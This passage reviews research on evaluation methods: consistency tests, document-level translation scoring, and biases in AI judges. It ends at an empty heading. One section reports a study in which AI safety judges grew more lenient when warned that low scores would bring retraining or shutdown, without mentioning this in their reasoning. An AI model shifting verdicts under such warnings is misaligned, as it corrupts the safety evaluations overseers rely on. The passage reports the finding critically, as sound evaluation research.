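Consistency tests group questions whose answers constrain each other. For example, "Is Oslo north of Rome?" and "Is Rome north of Oslo?" need opposite answers. A model that says A is older than B and B is older than C must also say that A is older than C. A test can also ask one question in several wordings, which should all get the same answer.

Average accuracy can't show whether answers contradict each other. Suppose a test consists of pairs like the one about Oslo and Rome. A model that always says "yes" contradicts itself on every pair and gets one of the two answers right, so its accuracy is 50%. Another model picks one of the two cities at random for each pair and answers both questions to match. It gets both answers right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the other half, so its accuracy is also 50%, but it never contradicts itself.

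Contradictions reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so if a share c of the pairs contain a contradiction, accuracy can be at most 1 − c/2. A model that contradicts itself in 30% of pairs is right at most 85% of the time. Consistency doesn't show that a model is accurate, because its answers can be consistent even if both are wrong in every pair.

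Some contradictions are only noise. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it will contradict itself in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) without favouring "yes" or either city. An evaluator can filter out much of this noise by asking each question several times and comparing the most common answers.

With an answer key, the evaluator can also count a group as correct only if every answer in it is right, as Gu and colleagues did with their matched safe and unsafe runs. A model that gets 80% of single questions right might get both answers right in 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on how often its errors fall in the same pair.

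Consistency and variety conflict, so an evaluator has to decide which one each prompt calls for. Every user who asks for the maximum dose of a medicine should get the same figure, while users who ask for a story idea should not all get the same idea. Zhang and colleagues discuss a harder case, a request for the best car to buy in 2023. One person would probably name the same car each time, but a group would name many, and it is unclear which a chatbot should resemble.

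### How many outputs to collect

The number of different answers rises with the number of samples. A model that spreads its answers evenly over ten ideas will produce about 6.5 of them in ten samples and nearly all ten in fifty, so counts are comparable only when every model and group of people provides the same number of answers. The share of matching pairs doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is the same for any sample size. Davey and colleagues used average similarity between pairs because they had 50 answers from each model but only about three from people.

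More samples make either measure more precise, but generating and comparing them takes a lot of work. Davey and colleagues had to generate 448,500 answers. Fifty answers to one prompt form 1,225 pairs, so having people or an AI judge compare every pair quickly becomes impractical. Because the pairs share answers, they are also much less informative than 1,225 independent comparisons. With ten answers, however, an evaluator can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model refuses one side's request 1% of the time, ten attempts have about a 90% chance of showing no refusal.

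## Context that raters see but scores do not record

After the dispute over Microsoft's claim, translation researchers began to show raters the whole document, but raters still scored one segment at a time and organisers still averaged those scores. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes how WMT produced its document and system scores this way by 2020. This approach relies on the assumption that raters who can see the document will lower at least one segment's score when the sentences don't fit together. Researchers did not test this assumption directly until 2026.

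### Three ways to score a segment

Direct Assessment, WMT's official method from 2017, is the 0-to-100 slider that Microsoft's raters used. It is fast, but it doesn't record what is wrong with a translation, and the scores vary so much that evaluators need many of them. In 2022, WMT added descriptions of the quality levels to the scale, which made raters agree more.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained raters highlight each error and give it a category, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error adds 1 and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Lower is better, and a segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7. Raters mark at most five errors per segment. They are instructed to pay particular attention to the document's context.

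Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to translations from WMT's 2020 campaign. WMT's English–German ranking had put one of three human translations last out of ten, but the professionals put all three at the top. WMT's raters could also see the document, so access to context can't explain the difference. Other professionals, who gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6, also put the human translations first. This suggests that the raters' expertise mattered more than whether they marked errors.

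Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between the two methods. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) have raters highlight errors as major or minor, without categories, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. Marking errors first is meant to make raters score more carefully. One English sentence in their data reads "I've entered the burrata dimension". The German translation used a verb for entering data into a computer, and the rater gave the translation 70. In a test on English–German translations, raters took a median of 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Both methods ordered 74 of 78 pairs of systems the same way as an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign.

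Professional translators used ESA for WMT's 2024 campaign, and researchers now use their annotations as reference data. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), for example, tests how well language models mark translation errors by comparing the models' annotations with the translators'. If ESA fails to record a type of error, a model gets no credit for finding it.

The interface for ESA shows the whole document, but it has no field for a verdict on the document. If a document has n segments and segment k scores e_k, the document's score is

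E = (1/n) × Σ e_k

Suppose an article of 13 segments uses two names for the same app. Each segment reads well alone, so a rater who notices the inconsistency has to decide which segment to penalise. Taking 20 points off one segment lowers the document's score by only about 1.5 points, even if readers end up believing there are two apps. Other raters might mark down every segment with the second name, or none.

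The comparison with MQM couldn't have revealed this weakness, because MQM also scores segments and averages them.

### Metrics that read the neighbouring sentences

Automatic metrics changed in a similar way. COMET, a widely used one, turns the source sentence, the translation and usually a human reference translation into numerical representations, then uses these to predict the score a human rater would give. *Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics* (Vernikos, Thompson and Mathur, 2022) extends it to doc-COMET, which places the two preceding sentences before the current one so that they influence its representation. Doc-COMET then discards the representations of the preceding sentences and scores the current sentence as usual.

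Context helps with words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. The English "it" can be "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to. When that noun was in an earlier sentence, the reference-free version of COMET chose the right pronoun 40.9% of the time without context and 72.6% with it. The researchers also added context to three other metrics or versions of metrics. Correlation with human scores rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, though few of the differences were statistically significant.

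The reference-based version of doc-COMET can't detect when a system changes a name between sentences. Vernikos and colleagues take the preceding sentences from the human reference, even when they score the system's translation, to avoid carrying over the system's mistakes. The metric therefore never receives the system's earlier version of the name to compare with the later one.

*SLIDE* (Raunak, Post and Kocmi, 2023) joins several consecutive sentences and has an existing metric score the block as if it were one sentence. It then moves the window along the document and averages the block scores. With six-sentence blocks, one reference-free version of COMET picked the better of two systems 84.3% of the time, compared with 77.0% for single sentences. That was about as good as a version with a human reference (83.9%). However, the 84.3% result was the best of many window settings, and two other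 models gained little or nothing from the method.

Raunak and colleagues point out that the systems they compared had all translated each sentence separately. None could have used the context to write a more coherent text, so the gain probably came from a better understanding of the source. SLIDE's results support using context to help a scorer interpret a sentence, but they are not evidence that it also helps to judge the sentence against its context.

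Longer inputs don't solve the problem either. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, joined sentences into longer texts and deleted one or two from either the source or the translation. MetricX-24's scores changed only slightly in response to these omissions and additions, even when the text was within the metric's length limit. Their own method splits a long translation into sentences, matches them with the source, gives the worst possible score to any sentence without a match, and averages the sentence scores. This catches a missing sentence but does not compare one sentence's wording with another's.

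### Documents assembled from several systems

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether scores reflect how well sentences fit together. They used English texts from WMT's 2025 test set and Korean translations by nine machine systems and one professional. Raters scored the same translations in three formats:

- Isolated segments, with no surrounding text.
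- Coherent documents, in which one system or translator had produced every segment.
- Mixed documents, in which consecutive segments came from different systems. The source text and the order of the sentences stayed the same.

If raters' scores reflect coherence, mixed documents should score lower and contain more marked errors than coherent ones. Breaks in coherence are easy to see in Korean because the verb at the end of a sentence shows how formal the speaker is being. In one mixed passage, three consecutive sentences shifted from a plain style to a formal polite one and then to an informal polite one, while the coherent version kept the plain style throughout.

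The material was 307 segments with ten translations each. Two raters scored every translation in each of three formats, which gave 18,420 judgements. The ten raters were professional translators and native Korean speakers, and they used ESA. They didn't know that some documents were mixtures, but they were instructed, with examples, to mark inconsistent names, terms and formality and to lower the segment's score as they would for any other error.

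In a separate check, Kim and colleagues showed three researchers 102 pairs of passages. Each pair contained a coherent and a mixed translation of the same six segments, with similar average quality. When asked which passage read like the work of one consistent translator, the researchers chose the coherent one in 87.3% of pairs (95% confidence interval 79.4% to 92.4%). The breaks were therefore easy to notice for someone looking for them.

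The translators' scores showed no such difference:

| | Isolated segments | Coherent documents | Mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (0–100) | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Segments with no errors marked | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Seconds per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |

Mixed documents scored slightly higher than coherent ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite and couldn't explain the result. The errors that raters marked didn't cluster at the breaks. In all three formats, about half of them were in the first or last fifth of a segment.

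### What the equivalence test shows

Microsoft treated the lack of a significant difference as success. Kim and colleagues instead used an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that two conditions are the same. They set a margin of 3 points and used two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference of +3 or more and a difference of −3 or less. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3.

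In 308 cases, the same rater scored the same segment in both kinds of document. Segments scored 1.00 point lower on average in the coherent documents (interval −2.05 to +0.04), so the two formats count as equivalent.

A margin of 3 points is generous, because eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in the ranking were smaller than that when raters scored coherent documents. But the upper end of the interval is only 0.04, so any average advantage for coherent documents is likely to be very small. The conclusion about average scores would hold even with a much narrower upper margin.

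The result for errors is less clear. The difference was well inside the equivalence margin of half an error per segment, about a fifth of the usual number. In the paired comparison, however, raters marked 0.15 more errors per segment in mixed documents, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25. This interval excludes zero, so raters probably marked slightly more errors when the text was incoherent. Both findings can be true, because an equivalence test can show that an effect is small, but not that it is absent. The extra errors seem to have been minor, since the count of major errors didn't rise, and they didn't lower the scores.

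### Rankings that moved

Kim and colleagues also compared the system rankings from the two kinds of document. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The human rankings had a tau of 0.778, above the threshold of 0.667 that the researchers had chosen for acceptable agreement. But they had also required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to clear that threshold. The interval runs from 0.539 to 0.911, so by their own rule the experiment didn't establish that the rankings agree.

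They attribute the wide interval to systems with nearly equal scores, whose order can change by chance, and prefer to compare groups of systems that don't differ significantly. The top group and the bottom system were nearly the same in both formats. Of the 45 pairs that the ten translations form, five changed order, and three of those were indeed close. The other two involve these systems:

| System | Isolated segments | Coherent documents | Mixed documents |
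|---|---|---|---|
| IRB-MT | 81.45 | 85.13 | 82.23 |
| GemTrans | 86.40 | 82.80 | 86.47 |
| Yolu | 80.93 | 79.25 | 82.77 |

IRB-MT was almost 6 points ahead of Yolu in coherent documents and half a point behind in mixed ones. It was 2.3 points ahead of GemTrans in coherent documents but 4.2 points behind in mixed ones. These shifts largely cancel out in the overall mean, so the equivalence test can't detect them. They could mean that some systems write more coherent documents than others and that raters' scores reflect this. They could also be noise, because only two people rated each coherent document and raters agreed poorly. The published results don't show which explanation is right, so the rankings are more doubtful than the averages.

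### Signs that raters used the context

Raters worked faster when they could see a document, taking 61 seconds per segment in coherent documents and 76 seconds per isolated segment. They were also fast with mixed documents, so the surrounding text seems to have saved time whether or not it was coherent.

Comparing scores across formats provides stronger evidence. For 230 document-system pairs, Kim and colleagues used the average score of the isolated segments to predict the average score in each kind of document. The isolated scores explained 52% of the variance for mixed documents but only 20% for coherent ones. They conclude that raters used the context when it was coherent and otherwise judged each segment alone. If they are right, context changed the scores of individual documents but did not make coherent documents score higher on average.

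The way raters were assigned could instead explain why coherent-document averages are harder to predict. In that format, the same two people score all of a system's segments, so an unusually strict rater lowers the whole average. In the other two formats, a system's segments can be spread over more raters, whose differences in strictness then partly cancel out. This alone would make coherent-document averages noisier.

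Kim and colleagues argue against noise as an explanation because raters agreed more about whole documents in the coherent format than in the other formats. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.19 for coherent documents, 0.15 for isolated segments and 0.13 for mixed documents. Segment by segment, however, agreement was lowest for coherent documents, at 0.15, compared with 0.17 and 0.23 for the other formats. They take this to mean that raters formed similar impressions of a coherent document but expressed them in different segments. All of these values are low and close together, and the figure for mixed documents is low partly because two raters' mixtures could contain different segments. Kim and colleagues call this evidence corroborating and not decisive.

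They sum up their results with the phrase "what is blind is the protocol, not the annotator". The experiment supports the claim about the protocol better than the claim about the annotator. The three researchers who recognised the coherent passages were not the ten translators who gave the scores. The researchers also saw two versions side by side and knew from the question what to look for, while the translators saw one version at a time and had many other errors to mark. Some translators may have noticed the breaks but not known where to mark them, and others may not have noticed them. Both cases would produce the same scores, so an evaluator who relies on the scores would miss the incoherence either way.

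### What the 14 metrics add

Kim and colleagues report that none of 14 automatic metrics distinguished coherent documents from mixed ones. Six of the 14 score each segment separately, so they couldn't have reacted to a break between segments. This almost entirely explains why those six produced identical rankings in the two conditions.

The other eight received longer passages, but several had little chance of detecting the breaks. d-BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference. The document version of xCOMET cuts off its input after 512 tokens (pieces of words) and gave scores near 0.16, far below its normal range. doc-COMET is designed to take its context from the human reference.

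Both document versions of MetricX passed the equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, but they would have failed with the 0.5-point margin the researchers stated for MetricX's 25-point scale. Unless these versions used a different scale, their equivalence is unproven. Both gave the mixed documents slightly better scores, so they show no sign of sensitivity to coherence either.

The most informative result comes from FALCON, which asks GPT-4.1 to judge a full document on nine criteria related to coherence. GPT-4.1 had the text, the instructions and a field for its verdict, but its scores for coherent and mixed documents differed by only 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.69 to +0.77. A missing field therefore can't explain why this AI judge, at least, failed to tell them apart.

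### Why the 2018 raters saw a difference

These results seem to conflict with the 2018 experiment by Läubli and colleagues, in which raters favoured human translations more when they read whole articles. But those raters gave one preference per article, so a rater who noticed three names for one app could choose the other version without deciding which sentence was at fault. The 2019 WMT results fit this explanation, because the human lead grew much more when raters gave the whole document one score than when they only had it in view.

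The raters in 2018 also compared two versions. Raters can easily see that a name should have stayed the same when the other version keeps it, which is hard to see from one translation alone. In Kim and colleagues' check with the paired passages, raters also compared versions and gave one verdict for the whole passage, and they showed a clear preference. In Kim and colleagues' *Discourse Dependency*, raters ranked competing versions of each segment and preferred the professional's work on segments with distant references. None of these studies varies the comparison and the size of the unit they judged separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the preferences.

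The 2018 and 2026 experiments also tested different faults. An article by the 2018 machine system contained wrong words, omissions and inconsistencies, any of which could affect the verdict. The 2026 experiment mixed segments from several systems, which changes only how consistent the text is. Its result therefore doesn't imply that the 2018 raters reacted only to coherence, or that scoring segments in context misses everything they noticed.

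### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one language pair and one scoring method. Kim and colleagues chose Korean because its levels of formality should make incoherence easy to notice, so they expected ESA to do best there. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence against the method, but doesn't show what would happen with other languages. MQM might do better if its list of errors included faults of the whole document, but nobody has tested such a version on mixed documents.

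Comparing coherent and mixed documents also can't show whether raters record the kinds of errors a single system makes, such as a mistranslated pronoun or a wrong guess about an omitted subject. Mixing makes formality, terminology and names inconsistent, but according to Kim and colleagues it adds no errors of this kind, so they are equally common in both sets of documents. They may be easier to record than inconsistent names, because a wrong pronoun is in a particular segment and the rater can highlight it.

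German would allow a harder test. If one system translates "hat" as "Hut", which is masculine, and the next system refers back to it with a feminine pronoun because its own translation used "Mütze", the mixture contains a pronoun error that neither system made.

Average scores with and without context were equivalent in fiction, news and social media, and the small differences were no larger for texts that should depend more on context. Almost 45% of the judgements concerned fiction but came from only two source documents, so the fiction result is weak evidence about novels in general.

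### Giving the judgement its own field

The obvious remedy is to keep the segment scores and add a question about the whole document. Kim and colleagues left such a question out because they wanted to test ESA as WMT uses it. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a related study, shows what the form could look like. Its annotators mark errors and score each translation with ESA, then give a separate score from 0 to 100 for how well the translation suits the purpose stated in an instruction. The second score lets them record that an accurate translation is wrong for its audience. The study used one annotator per language, so it can't show whether two people would give similar scores.

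The main difficulty is getting raters to agree. WMT moved to segment scores partly because longer texts take more effort to rate and raters agree less about them. Kocmi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Castilho for the lower agreement. But agreement can be low for segments too. The 2018 raters agreed about as much on articles as on sentences, or more, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, no segment score had an alpha above 0.23.

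Raters might agree more if they were asked a more specific question. The three researchers who looked for the work of one translator reached an alpha of 0.73, far above the alpha for any of the ESA scores. Their task was easier, because one passage in each pair had been deliberately broken and the outputs of real systems differ less. It also measured only consistency, so a translation that gets a name wrong in the same way throughout would pass. Comparing ten translations of one document in pairs would take 45 comparisons.

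Whole-document scores also provide much less data. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, two ratings of each of 23 documents would give a system 46 scores, compared with 614 for segments. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 14, about what the researchers observed for segments, the standard error of a system's average would rise from 0.6 to 2.1 points. This comparison exaggerates the loss of precision, because segments from one document are not independent. Still, a small difference in coherence between two systems would be undetectable without many more documents. Adding the document question to the existing task would keep the segment scores, and would have taken 460 more answers per format on top of 6,140.

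Evaluators would still have to report the new score separately. If it were averaged with 13 segment scores, a 20-point drop in it would lower the average by about 1.4 points, which is hardly more visible than before. Evaluators can test the question on mixed documents before relying on it, because raters who answer it properly should score those documents clearly lower than coherent ones.

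## What AI judges do with added context

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 read the full documents but still gave coherent and mixed ones almost the same score. This shows that an AI judge can ignore context it has. It can also make the opposite mistake and change its verdict because of something in the prompt that is irrelevant to quality, such as another judge's earlier score.

### Judging answers against a supplied text

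Many AI systems answer from text they receive with the question, such as search results or a report to summarise. A judge of these answers has to read the text too, because an answer can sound right and have no support in it. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench to test how well judges do this. Each of its 2,000 test cases contains a request, a supporting text and two responses, one of which is better. The judge has to apply four criteria in order:

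1. Refusal. If the text doesn't contain the answer, a response that says so beats one that answers anyway. If the text does contain it, the answer beats the refusal.
2. Faithfulness. Of two real answers, the better one makes only claims that the text supports.
3. Completeness. If both are equally faithful, the one that covers more of the essential information wins.
4. Conciseness. If both are equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins.

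A thorough answer with an invented detail loses to a less thorough one without it. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it picks the better response both times. Random guessing scores 25%.

The best of 20 models was OpenAI's o1, with 55.3%. The best specialised judge, SFRJudge-70B, scored 51.4%. The average hides large differences between criteria in o1's results:

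| Criterion | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, text contains the answer | 96.0% | – |
| Refusal, text lacks the answer | 48.4% | – |
| Faithfulness | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Completeness | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 27.0% |

The 96.0% is less impressive next to the 48.4% below it, because a judge that never read the text and always preferred a real answer to a refusal would score 100% on the first row and 0% on the second. On conciseness, o1's 15.3% is below chance, which suggests it prefers longer answers. The worse response in those pairs averaged 281 tokens, compared with 116 for the better one.

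A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations for their correct verdicts. Counting only the verdicts based on the right criterion lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. This check depends on another AI judge, and a written explanation may not reflect what decided the verdict. Accuracy rose only slightly when judges were told which criterion applied to each pair instead of being given all four, so the order of the criteria wasn't their main difficulty.

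Xu and colleagues conclude that judges are inconsistent rather than consistently wrong, but their figures for o1 don't support this. It picked the better response in both orders in 55.3% of pairs and in at least one order in 68.3%, so it was wrong both times in 31.7% and right only once in 13.0%. The conclusion fits weaker judges better. OffsetBias, a specialised judge with 8 billion parameters, was right in both orders in 32.6% of pairs and in at least one in 73.1%, so its accuracy depended on the order in about 40%. Xu and colleagues see the 73.1% as a sign of untapped potential, but random guessing would give 75%.

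### Newer scores

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.2% accuracy on the same benchmark for a reward model, which is trained to give each response a single number. It scores the two responses separately, so their order can't affect the result, and random guessing gets 50% rather than 25%. A fairer comparison uses o1's accuracy averaged over the two orders, which is (55.3 + 68.3)/2 = 61.8%. This reduces the reward model's lead from about 20 points to about 13.

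Coman and colleagues trained four such models on about 4,000 pairs of answers, chosen so that the better answer was the one the supplied documents supported. The gains were largest when the documents didn't contain the answer. In these cases, their models preferred the refusal 66% to 83% of the time, compared with 8% to 31% for reward models trained on general preferences. When they left the documents out of the training, overall accuracy was only 52% to 57%. The models had learned little from the preferences alone, so the improvement came mostly from learning to compare answers with the documents.

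*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026) finds the same weakness in a newer set of models. Most open-weight models and specialist reward models scored only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and they often preferred an attempted answer to a justified refusal. Additional training helped, but the training data included pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark's style. Unlike o1, many of these models favoured shorter responses, possibly because the study scored open-weight models by the probability they assigned to a response, and a longer text usually has a lower total probability. Neither study tested a leading proprietary model newer than o1.

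### Longer texts and longer answers

Judges on ContextualJudgeBench generally did worse as the supporting text and the responses got longer. The average accuracy of six of the stronger judges ranged from 43% to 64% for the shortest responses and from 12% to 58% for the longest, depending on the length of the supporting text. SFRJudge-70B was the exception, and its accuracy changed little with either length.

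Part of this decline may come from the mix of cases. The pairs that test conciseness in answers to questions have the longest responses, averaging 199 tokens, compared with 64 to 106 for the other seven groups. Judges also do worst on these pairs, for reasons unrelated to reading difficulty. The benchmark's longest length range starts at 256 tokens, only a few paragraphs, so it can't show how judges handle a full report. There is still little evidence on that, although the next study lists a 2026 benchmark for long-form outputs, by Chen and colleagues, among those showing surprisingly poor results for AI judges.

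### Explaining unfamiliar terms

Safety judges need context when language changes. A judge may not recognise a request about alcohol if it uses a slang word coined after the judge's training ended. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether explaining the word helps. They gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised safety models, requests that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

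They define a judge's sensitivity as the share of verdicts that change when the explanation is added:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(x_i with c_i, s) ≠ f(x_i, s)]

Here x_i is the request, c_i the explanation, s the safety rules and f the judge's verdict. The formula counts changes in both directions, so a judge that replaces correct verdicts with wrong ones also scores high. Alloula and colleagues therefore report accuracy measures alongside it.

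On 194 English requests that used terms or events from after July 2024, explanations of them raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. GPT-OSS's score rose by 0.09, while Qwen3's fell slightly. With explanations, some smaller, less powerful models did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations of regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms.

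In the multilingual set, judges kept the same verdict on over 70% of requests when given an explanation, whether it belonged to that request or a different one. Alloula and colleagues find this surprising, but an explanation doesn't change the correct label, so keeping a verdict is a fault only if the verdict was wrong. Their better evidence is that judges changed more verdicts on requests with rarer words, which suggests that judges rely on an explanation mainly when they have no clear verdict without it.

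### Changing the safety rules

Organisations also disagree about what is safe. A newspaper may need descriptions of violence that a children's app forbids. Alloula and colleagues measure how far a judge follows a change in the rules with a second formula, in which the request stays the same and the rules change from s to s′:

steerability = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(x_i, s′) ≠ f(x_i, s)]

Researchers wrote two alternatives to their standard rules for AI judges. One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, so even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" should be judged unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the new rules should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but judges changed only about 5% on average.

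Measuring agreement with human labels under the standard rules wouldn't have revealed this. Judges were about as accurate with no rules as with those rules, which suggests that they were applying a similar standard learned in training. An evaluator could write a detailed policy, see high accuracy, and wrongly conclude that the judge had followed it.

Alloula and colleagues then removed the words "safe" and "unsafe". They asked judges to sort requests into class 1 and class 2, defined by the same criteria with no mention of safety. Steerability more than doubled but still fell short of the required level. Since the criteria hadn't changed, the judges must have been able to apply more of them than they had before.

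The researchers explain this with an informal version of Bayes' rule, in which a judge combines its prior from training with the evidence in the prompt. Suppose training has left a judge with odds of 50 to 1 that a neutral question about self-harm is "safe", and the new rules count as evidence of 10 to 1 for "unsafe". The odds are still 5 to 1 in favour of "safe", so the verdict doesn't change. If the labels are instead "class 1" and "class 2", training favours neither, so the judge starts at even odds and the same evidence favours class 2 by 10 to 1.

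This explanation fits the results, but it isn't a measurement of what happens inside the models. Developers may also have trained models to resist instructions that redefine safety, since attackers use such instructions. In another test, the rules counted only ball sports as unsafe. Most judges applied this rule perfectly to requests about sport. But when requests were dangerous in the ordinary sense, and therefore safe under the rule, the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of them. This resistance to redefining safety may be desirable in a general safety filter.

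AI judges may use new facts about a case more readily than new rules. For example, o3 lowered its safety ratings after it received a vulnerable user's profile.

### Anchoring on an earlier score

Developers often have an AI judge score a draft, send it back for revision, and score the new version. The first score may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the revision. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that earlier score affects the second judgement. Anchoring bias is named after an effect in people, whose estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant.

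Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. In one condition, they saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, they also saw an attempt number, a statement that the text was a revision, and a "prior score", which was a random number below 4.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
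| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the strongest models had the largest drops, so neither size nor general ability prevented them.

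Whether the judges were anchoring in the usual sense is less clear. If they were, lower prior scores would have pulled their scores down further. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 without the extra information, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score, but how high the prior score was made almost no difference. On a summarisation task, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. The extra lines also included an attempt number, so the prior score may not explain the whole effect.

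It can be reasonable for a judge to give weight to an earlier score, since a real one would be some evidence about the text and nobody told the judges that this one was random. But a second judgement is useful mainly because it is independent. If the second judge partly copies the first, their agreement looks like confirmation but adds little.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 commercial messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older AI classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these (21.6%) when it reviewed them without the old label, and 25 (11.3%) when the prompt included the wrong label. The paper's claim that the extra information "blocks 48% of error corrections" refers to the relative fall. The absolute fall is about 10 percentage points.

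The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, and to these the researchers attached a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of them correctly without any label. When given the wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of those 167, or 10.2%.

Two remedies gave mixed results. One told the judge to disregard earlier scores and labels. On the 219 messages, this eliminated the average loss of accuracy, and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts (4.3%) switched to the wrong label. The other asked the judge to reason step by step, and 20 of 149 correct verdicts (13.4%) switched. On a single summarisation task scored from 0 to 5, neither remedy reduced the effect, and step-by-step reasoning increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points. But either remedy helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the old classifier's errors. Even when shown the wrong label, it corrected 22.5% of them, slightly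 more than with the plain prompt and no label.

### Judges told what their verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling an AI judge what its evaluation is for changes its safety verdicts. They had three open-weight models label the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The first didn't mention consequences. The others added either that low scores would lead to retraining, that they would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

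The researchers expected the first two warnings to make judges more lenient and the third to make them stricter, but on average judges became more lenient in all three conditions. The largest shift they highlight came from DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe without a warning and 23.3% after reading about deployment. The paper's summary links this 9.8-point fall to the threats of retraining and shutdown, but the detailed results list it under deployment. For the same judge and responses, the threat of shutdown lowered the rate by 2.3 points.

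The typical effect is also smaller than the paper states. The paper reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two safety benchmarks, but its detailed results for those benchmarks give averages of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Most of the leniency comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard, the other benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter about all four types of response when told about deployment.

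The experiment also lacks a neutral control. All three warnings add a paragraph marked "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" that the baseline doesn't have. Any remark about an evaluation might have had the same effect, which would explain why good and bad consequences pushed verdicts the same way. Adding a neutral paragraph of the same length would have tested this.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for references to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which ought to turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful text, so a count of zero could mean that the search didn't work. Even a working keyword search would miss cases where the consequences influenced the reasoning but weren't mentioned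 in it.

### Other items in the same prompt

To save money, developers often put many unrelated items into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. The judge has then read the other items before it reaches each verdict, a problem that shuffling and separate scoring solve for human raters. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured the effect on three tasks: spotting harmful comments, marking students' short answers, and estimating star ratings from reviews. Each task had 2,000 items, judged in random batches of 25.

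Placing the same item in a different batch changed 11% to 22% of verdicts on harm and student answers for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% for four models with 14 to 32 billion. One model marked a student's correct answer as correct when it appeared alone and in one batch, but as only partly correct in two other batches. On star ratings, an easier task, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed.

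The models' overall agreement with human labels was nearly the same with batches as with single items. Batching therefore made the verdicts less stable but not clearly worse on average. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy wouldn't show this instability, but it would be unfair to a student whose mark depended on the batch.

Even a small influence on a judge's underlying opinion can change many verdicts. Suppose the judge passes an item if a hidden score exceeds a threshold, with half of the items above it. If the surrounding items account for a share D of the variance in the score, and the scores are normally distributed, two random batches give different verdicts with probability

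arccos(1 − D)/π

The share of verdicts that differ rises from 4.5% when D is 1% to 14.4% when D is 10%. The changes come from items close to the threshold, where a small difference is enough to change the verdict.

Grading each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority vote still left 52% to 60% of the differences between batches. The vote averages out the effect of an item's position, but the item still shares its prompt with the same 24 neighbours every time. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving ambiguous items a prompt of their own.

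### One answer or two

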